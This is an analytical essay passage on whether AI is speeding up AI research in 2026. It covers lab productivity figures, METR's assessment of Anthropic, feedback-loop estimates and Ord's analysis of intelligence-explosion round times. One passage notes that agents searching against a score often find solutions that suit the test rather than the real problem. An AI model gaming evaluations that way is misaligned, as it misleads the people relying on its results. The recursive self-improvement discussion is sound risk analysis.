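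OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a great deal.

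Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total. People also still have to supervise the work. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The largest number comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The company reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models writing code for its own staff, had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can only grow a hundredfold if it starts at 1 per cent or less, so the increase partly reflects how little OpenAI had been using before. It also shows that OpenAI thought the agents worth a much larger part of its limited supply of chips. But the figure measures only how much compute the company used for coding, and that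 compute could have been used for experiments instead.

OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with any of these measures, because the parts of research that AI speeds up least will delay the rest. At Anthropic, people now write code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company also now has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Estimates of AI's effect are smaller when they measure research progress more directly. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code, and its researchers think they get about four times as much done. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company estimated in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research as a whole by a factor of less than two, though it called the research "significantly faster" than it would be without AI.

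### Where AI beats researchers

AI does best when the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so a 52-fold gain does not mean Anthropic could train its real models 52 times faster. The model's gain can still be compared with a person's, because both started from the same program.

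A second experiment left more of the work to the AI. The problem was to get good performance from a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise its training. Anthropic measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

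The agents chose their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. An agent that can try thousands of ideas against a score will often find one that suits the test better than it suits the underlying problem.

The record on debugging is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own recent tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the cause to a single obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. This one success doesn't outweigh the low pass rate in the tests,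 but the tests date from the spring of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

Judgement is harder to test because research decisions rarely have a correct answer. In records of real sessions, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better in 51 per cent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview as better in 64 per cent.

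Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So the test is good evidence that the models are improving, but it does not show that they generally choose better than researchers. The models may be most useful for catching researchers' mistakes.

People still choose nearly all of the research problems to work on. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Some evidence suggests that AI-generated ideas look better than they are. In an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, specialists rated AI-generated research ideas higher than human ones. When the group later had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, the ratings of the AI's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas.

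One Anthropic employee said that people come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Most of this gain is in speed, the kind of gain that a shortage of chips limits most. There is still little evidence that AI has better judgement than good researchers.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If this is right, AI can speed up most of the work without learning to choose problems well. People would still have to choose the problems, which would limit the speed-up.

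### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were making research much faster, AI models should be improving faster too. One measure of their progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic notes that this horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length of these tasks doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, so judging by these three models alone, progress would seem to have slowed. The evidence for acceleration comes from the longer record of models from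 all companies.

The measure is also reaching its limit. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of the range its tasks could measure. METR needs longer tasks to track later models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining the results of many tests into one scale, so that harder tests can measure progress once models master the easier ones. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and nearly twice as fast afterwards. It more recently estimated a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

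Both measures show an acceleration, but it came too early for AI help to explain much of it. METR had noticed the faster growth in time horizons by March 2025, about a year after it began. At that time, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A likelier cause is that in 2024 companies began training models to reason through problems step by step, using methods that human researchers had devised.

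A second acceleration may have started in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI judged that this beat the earlier trend, and found a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Two models from competing companies are better evidence of an acceleration than one, but their scores could still reflect a brief jump of the kind that a larger training run produces.

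Some researchers would prefer a measure taken directly from training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in the company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss fell over time at both companies. But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it could miss much of the improvement that matters for AI research.

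### More chips or more help

Companies were adding chips and staff throughout this period. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold, the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and the staff of leading companies two- to threefold. Any of these increases could make models improve faster, even without help from AI.

Their figures make it possible to estimate how much each would matter. Comparing models in Epoch AI's data, they find that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, so a doubling adds about 4.5. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same, the pace of progress would be:

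*points per year = 4.5 × (doublings of compute + doublings of efficiency)*

In the first row of the table, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold. The other rows change one or both of these figures.

| Case | Compute grows | Efficiency grows | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 17 |
| Efficiency doubles twice as often | 4.5-fold | 9-fold | 24 |
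| Compute grows three times as much | 13.5-fold | 3-fold | 24 |
| Efficiency doubles twice as often, compute stays fixed | none | 9-fold | 14 |

The first row is a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would raise the overall pace by only about 40 per cent, because growth in compute supplies more than half of the total. A company could produce the same acceleration by buying more chips, and nobody could tell from the scores which had happened. By the same formula, slightly more than twice the training compute would produce a 5-point jump like the one in November.

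The last row is the one relevant to a software intelligence explosion. Even if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, models would improve slightly more slowly than they do now. They would improve even more slowly if much of the gain in efficiency depends on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

Combined figures can also mislead, because total revenue can grow faster without any one company speeding up. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up mainly because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. The added revenue still helps research because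 it pays for more chips, but it does not require AI to have made any researcher more productive.

The best way to separate these causes is to look inside a company, as METR did between mid-August and late October 2026, when Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

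This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

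The estimate also fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR compared the pace with a year earlier, when Anthropic had fewer chips and staff, whereas Anthropic compared its research with what the same company could do without AI. For example, if AI made progress 1.6 times as fast and the additional chips and staff made it a further 1.25 times as fast, the pace would double. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which AI companies can most easily train their models to do.

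## 2026: how short one round of improvement can become

Most of the gains companies report from AI so far are in speed. What further speedups could achieve depends on how fast a single model can think and how much of each round of improvement consists of thinking.

### How fast current models work

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives a speed of 62 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The firm measured 54 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, though another reading was 71. At 60 tokens per second, a model writes about 18 times as fast as people normally speak.

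Customers can pay to have some Claude models write up to 2.5 times as fast with no change in their abilities, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same speed-up for the company's newest model at double the usual price.

Specialised chips add more speed. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). An ordinary chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from separate memory, a delay that Leitl pointed out in 1996. Cerebras reduces this delay by putting processors and memory together on one giant chip, as OpenAI (2026) explained when the two companies became partners. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras ran the open model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the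 best provider using graphics chips.

By October, OpenAI was also selling GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times its standard speed on ordinary Nvidia chips. Harris (2026) writes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI's own models helped optimise the software. This is a small version of Solomonoff's loop, with AI making AI faster through code instead of new chips. Harris does not say how much of the gain came from the models' work and how much from giving each request more hardware.

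Faster writing doesn't speed up a whole job by the same amount. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* reports that, in Cerebras' own test, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. If the model really was writing 14 times as fast, writing had taken about 88 per cent of the original time, and other things, such as running programs, the remaining 12 per cent. Even if writing were instant, the model would then finish these tasks less than nine times as fast.

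Speed can also improve answers, because a faster model can do more reasoning before a deadline. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model's five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering.

| Effort | Minutes per task | Score on a combined index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 57 |

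If whole tasks ran eight times as fast, the maximum setting would take 2.4 minutes, less than the lowest setting takes now, so the customer could have the 14 extra points without waiting any longer. More speed after that would probably add very little, because each doubling of time tends to add fewer points at the higher settings. Going from low to medium roughly doubles the time and adds nine points, while going from extra high to maximum also roughly doubles it but adds two. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million tokens on the same tests and scored 50, whereas GPT-6 Astra on medium wrote 18 million and scored 52. The index does not measure research ability, but on these tests using a better model helped more than doing several times as much thinking.

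### What a faster model costs

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. It can then use them for many requests, so companies process requests in batches. A larger batch makes better use of the chips, but each request waits longer for its next token. Suppose reading the numbers takes 10 milliseconds and each request adds 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
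|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,091 |

In this made-up case, nearly doubling a request's speed, from 50 to 99 tokens per second, cuts the company's total output by 98 per cent. Companies can reduce the trade-off by spreading a model over more chips, so that each reads a smaller part, but the chips then have to exchange results. Either way, the faster request uses hardware that could have served other requests. Vercel, which resells access to the model, describes fast mode in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* as a setting that gives each request more compute.

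Anthropic's prices allow a rough estimate of whether the trade would help research. If double the price reflects double the chip time per token, an agent that writes 2.5 times as fast uses five times as many chips. A company running 1,000 agents could then run 200 fast ones instead. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, cutting the number of researchers to a fifth slows progress by a factor of about 1.6, and making them think 2.5 times as fast speeds it up by about the same factor. The company would therefore gain little or nothing by switching all its agents, but it could still gain by speeding up only the few whose results the others are waiting for.

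### A million copies and a million times the speed

Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The speed-ups on sale in 2026 range from 2.5-fold to 14-fold. Companies can therefore increase the number of AI researchers far more than the speed of each one.

One researcher who thinks a million times faster is more useful than a million copies who think at normal speed. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, and each step takes a day of thought at normal speed and needs the result of the one before. The fast researcher finishes in about 86 seconds. The million copies still need 1,000 days, unless one of them finds a shortcut.

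If the project consists of a million separate tasks, the fast researcher can do them one after another in the time the copies take to do them side by side. So it can do everything the copies can, provided it can keep track of the work and needs nothing from the slower world outside.

Real research lies between these cases. Extra copies are nearly as good as extra speed for searching through many possibilities that a computer can check. They are worse when they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for it. If λ, which measures how well simultaneous research adds up, is 0.6 as before, a million copies would make progress only about 4,000 times as fast as one. Better coordination might raise λ, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand other agents. But even with perfect coordination, a step can't begin until its inputs exist.

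### Why the length of a round matters

An improvement to an AI system can't help with the next one until somebody has found it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date.

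His everyday example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Most models of an intelligence explosion have no such steps, because in them each tiny gain starts helping as soon as it appears.

This assumption can change the result completely. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows each year by its own square:

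*next year's capability = this year's capability + (this year's capability)²*

*1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, about 11 trillion*

If the same growth happens continuously, capability reaches infinity after exactly one year. In yearly rounds, it reaches only 2 by then and 11 trillion after six years, and it remains finite at every later date. Growth in yearly rounds is still faster than any exponential, because the factor by which capability grows each year keeps rising.

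Ord proves that singular growth requires two things. The round times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the gains must add up without limit. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Suppose every round takes at least a month. At most 12 rounds fit into a year and 1,200 into a century. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. The same holds for any other minimum above zero.
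2. To reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds must finish before it. This is possible only if all the round times together add up to a finite total.
3. Shrinking rounds are not enough by themselves. Let the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year. So do the next four, the next eight and the next sixteen. The total therefore passes every number. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, but infinitely many never fit.
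4. Now let the rounds take 1/2 a year, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After each round, the time left in the year equals the length of the round that has just ended. The total approaches one year without passing it, so infinitely many rounds fit into a year.
5. The gains matter too. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, infinitely many of them add up to only 2. If every gain is 1, the total has no limit. The same is true of gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, for the reason given in step 3.
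6. If both conditions hold, pick any level of capability. A finite number of rounds reaches it, and they all finish before the limiting date. Capability therefore passes every level before that date.

Success on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other.

| Round times | Gain in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | The square of current capability | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
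| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … years | Any finite amount | Never infinite |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … years | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | Levels off |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … years | Always 1 | Infinite after 1 year |

One objection is that companies don't improve AI in separate rounds, but work on many changes at once and adopt them at different times. Ord answers this with a continuous version in which today's progress depends on how capable the AI was some time ago. If that delay is fixed, growth can again be faster than exponential but cannot be singular. So the result depends on the delay and doesn't require separate rounds.

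### The rounds available

AI can improve AI through several loops, and the quickest ones change the least.

| What improves | Time for one round | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The technology for making chips | Decades | Physics |
| The supply of chips, by building factories | Years | The manufacturing technology |
| The model, by training a new one | About 3 months for training, plus the research before it | The chips |
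| The model, by training it further | Much less than a new training run | Most of what the model learned before |
| The software around the model | Seconds or longer | The model itself |

Ord estimates that a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades to develop. The three-month figure for a training run comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and it may be out of date because companies seldom publish the length of their runs. The software in the last row includes the model's instructions, its tools and the programs that let several copies work together.

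An agent could rewrite the software around itself every few seconds, but Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, so it would fail the condition on gains. New chips and new models leave much more room for improvement, but each round takes a long time. As far as anyone knows, no loop has both rounds that shrink towards zero and gains that never run out.

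The gap between releases is a poor guide to the length of a round, because a company can develop several models at once. A car factory may likewise deliver a car every minute, though each car takes much longer to build. Artificial Analysis records that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days in September 2026. That would be a week-long round only if GPT-6 Sol had done the work that produced GPT-6.1 Sol.

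Smaller rounds of improvement inside a company are getting shorter. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that with Ultrafast mode they can repeat this cycle several times in a working day. Ultrafast mode saves time only where the model's thinking causes the wait, so an experiment that keeps a thousand chips busy all night takes just as long as before.

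### Training time as an obstacle

Even if AI systems did all the research instantly, they would still have to train each successor. According to Forethought, leading models were coming out one to two years apart in early 2025. If a round takes 15 months, including three for training, instant research would cut it to three months, making it five times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from shorter training.

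Eth and Davidson argue that this would probably delay a software intelligence explosion, not prevent it. Suppose training takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If it did this repeatedly, the runs would keep getting shorter. They add that companies would have a strong reason to do so, because a model that took months to train might be obsolete by the time it was finished. Some improvements, such as better tools and further training, do not need a new model.

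In a separate note for Forethought, Davidson estimated how much retraining slows acceleration. His median estimate was that software must double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole round twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters more when the feedback is more explosive. If research would otherwise double in speed after a single doubling of software, retraining raises the requirement to two.

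That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden change, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes 30 or 100 days. At that point, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
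|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining doubles or triples the wait in most of these cases. A company that had already shortened its training runs would lose less time, so the length of runs just before AI takes over the research could matter a good deal. Davidson calls the note rough. The model leaves out improvements that need no retraining, and including them would shorten the delays.

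All these figures assume that when training needs half as much computation, it takes half as long. But training is a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so it has the same problem as the 1,000-step project. Extra chips can speed up each adjustment only up to a point. Davidson notes that if companies cannot divide the work finely enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

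Training runs also wouldn't get very short soon. If one in six software doublings goes into halving the training time, cutting a 100-day run to one day takes about 40 doublings, a trillion-fold improvement. Software might well reach Davidson and Houlden's ceiling before then. If training times shortened only enough to keep pace with research in their median forecast, a 100-day run would still take about 50 days after a million-fold improvement.

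### An explosion without infinity

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, no intelligence explosion can meet Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, which requires capability to reach infinity, unless capability is measured on a scale that can reach infinity without implying anything impossible.

But growth that never reaches infinity can still be very fast. Suppose that each round doubles capability and the first takes 90 days. Each later round takes two-thirds as long as the one before, down to a minimum of 10 days. Seventeen rounds then fit into the first year, and capability rises about 131,000-fold. At the original pace, those rounds would have taken more than four years, and the last 11 alone would have taken 2.7 years instead of 110 days. This is an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, although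 growth is only exponential once the rounds stop getting shorter.

Ord broadly expects progress to start at a pace that people set, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit. In his account, the acceleration happens mainly while the rounds are getting shorter, and how fast progress eventually gets depends on how short they can become.

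Singular growth, on the other hand, can be slow for a very long time. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1 ÷ *n*^1.01 years and adds 1 ÷ *n* to capability. Capability reaches infinity after about a century, but gains only about 69 points in the first 50 years. In another example, the *n*th round takes 1 ÷ *n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, capability grows to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. This would be much more dangerous to live through than the first example, even though capability never becomes infinite.

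Nobody can distinguish singular from non-singular growth by measuring it over a limited period, because both conditions concern all later rounds. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year, but it would never become infinite in a finite time. Companies know how long their rounds take, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to report it, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers.

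## 2026: whether the feedback loop is strong enough

How short the rounds become depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Several people estimated this between September and November 2026. Although they used much of the same data, their estimates ranged from a tenth of the strength needed for an intelligence explosion to slightly more than enough.

### Once round the loop

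Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models help researchers get more done, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly each of these responds to the one before and multiply the three together:

*strength of the loop = capability gained from efficiency × research gained from capability × efficiency gained from research*

Suppose the feedback loop has a strength of 0.6. An idea that makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient then eventually leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent, which leads to another 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. If the strength is one or more, the total grows without limit. Above one, progress keeps speeding up even if the company never adds another researcher or chip.

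Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take the efficiency gained from research, which is *r*, to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. For the capability gained from efficiency they use 6.5, meaning that models gain 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They have almost no evidence on how much research a more capable model adds, so they work out how much it would have to add for the strength to reach one:

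*1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15*

One more point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They then make a rough estimate of the current figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four, so:

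*0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6*

Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a gain of 9 per cent per point, the company gets about 1.5 times as much research done. But when *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so without more staff or chips each doubling would take longer than the last.

Even 0.6 is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. They also note that people's work is only one input to research, so making people four times as productive produces less than four times as much research. Anthropic's August estimate suggests the true factor might be at most two. If it were two, the gain would be about 4.4 per cent per point and the strength about 0.3.

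But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the tools changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 7 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 9 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be almost 17 per cent per point, which is enough. If the total gain was only twofold, it would all have to come from the last four or five points to be enough. Nobody has published productivity figures for successive models that would show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

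A different value of *r* could also change the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of efficiency per year, but they also cite Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold yearly gain from all software improvements. That would raise *r* to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to 1.2, and each point would have to add only about 7 per cent. However, a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5. Together with the usual growth in training compute, it would have raised scores by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI has measured about 14.

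The 6.5 figure describes the effect of training compute. It applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm is worth as much as a bigger training run, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were planning large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs. This is plausible, and academic laboratories already look for such methods to some extent, but nobody knows how many exist.

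All of this leaves out the revenue that more capable models bring in, which buys chips and data that make models more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to the software loop in a fuller version of their model, so the combined strength of the loops can exceed one even if software alone falls short. The larger economic loops are slower, though, and people can block them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

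### Where Naam's lower figure could come from

Ramez Naam, whose earlier calculation about the difficulty of designing minds appeared among the objections, returned to the subject in September with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this estimate puts the loop's current strength at 0.1 to 0.2.

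Naam cites their model for his chart of the loop's strength, so the gap between 0.6 and his figure probably comes from the inputs, most likely the gain in research per point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate this gain, using budgets instead of surveys. If a company spends its money sensibly, each input's share of the budget shows how much the company gains from a little more of that input. For example, if 10 per cent of research spending goes on running models, 1 per cent more AI labour adds about 0.1 per cent to research. Older work by Epoch AI implies that one more point of capability is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour, so it would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research. Multiplying by 6.5 gives about 0.1 to 0.2, which matches Naam's range.

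The table compares these ways of estimating the gain. It keeps *r* at 1 and the capability gained from efficiency at 6.5 throughout.

| Assumption | Research gained per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI made research 4 times as productive over 16 points | 9% | 0.6 |
| AI made it twice as productive | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| Running models takes 10% of the research budget | 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2 |
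| Running models takes 50% of the research budget | 7.5–15% | 0.5–1 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 1 |

The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, because AI companies have not published this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It is also changing quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. A company whose spending is changing that fast has probably not found the best amount yet, so its past budgets may understate what the models are worth to it.

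Even if AI replaced every researcher, companies would still need chips for experiments. If experiments took half of the budget, the budget method would put the strength of the loop between 0.5 and just under 1, which is too weak to cause an explosion by itself. Something else would have to add to it, such as AI that needs less compute to run, so that the same chips could do more AI labour.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of which row of the table is closest. METR estimates that progress has doubled in speed, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

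A loop that is too weak for an explosion can still produce a speed-up like this. While staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and a loop with a strength of 0.2 makes it only 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimate therefore fits the survey figure better than Naam's does, but the bottom of its range fits Naam's too. A sudden improvement in coding agents could also double the pace for a while even if the loop is weak.

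Salvaggio is suspicious of the estimate. Besides the missing evidence, he notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that METR was wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat one company's partly hidden data as conclusive.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. An earlier METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, was less encouraging. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Competitors spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agent was cheaper at first, but found almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a program that people had already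 optimised heavily. Still, it suggests that agents may find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, so that AI would help less as research continues.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop needs AI that is good at AI research, but not necessarily at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. For example, companies might already have enough compute to train models that surpass people at optimising programs, but too little data to train models that surpass people at managing a hospital.

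Narrow progress would probably cover any work that a computer can easily check, including much of programming and mathematics. Models could then solve famous mathematical problems every week while improving only slowly at messier jobs. Narrow progress could also spread to other kinds of work. For example, an AI assigned only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything.

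AI helps with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of the first process, the total falls to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then about $56 million, but never below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this rapid early progress followed by a slowdown a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. If a program already runs at half a chip's full speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

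The current strength of the feedback loop does not determine what happens later. Its strength could rise above one for a few months and then fall back. In a July note for METR, two of the authors called the whole calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In a second article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the tests on which AI does best exaggerate its ability to do real research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the tasks that models complete are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than one would predict from the models' scores on the Epoch index and METR's tests.

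A constant 33-fold gap would mostly mean that real work lags the tests by less than two years, since 33 is about five doublings and time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. A growing gap would matter more, and Naam finds that the gap grew at OpenAI between June and October. That is a short period, but if the trend continued, the tests would overstate how quickly AI is taking over research as well as how much it can do now.

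### Tasks that only people can do

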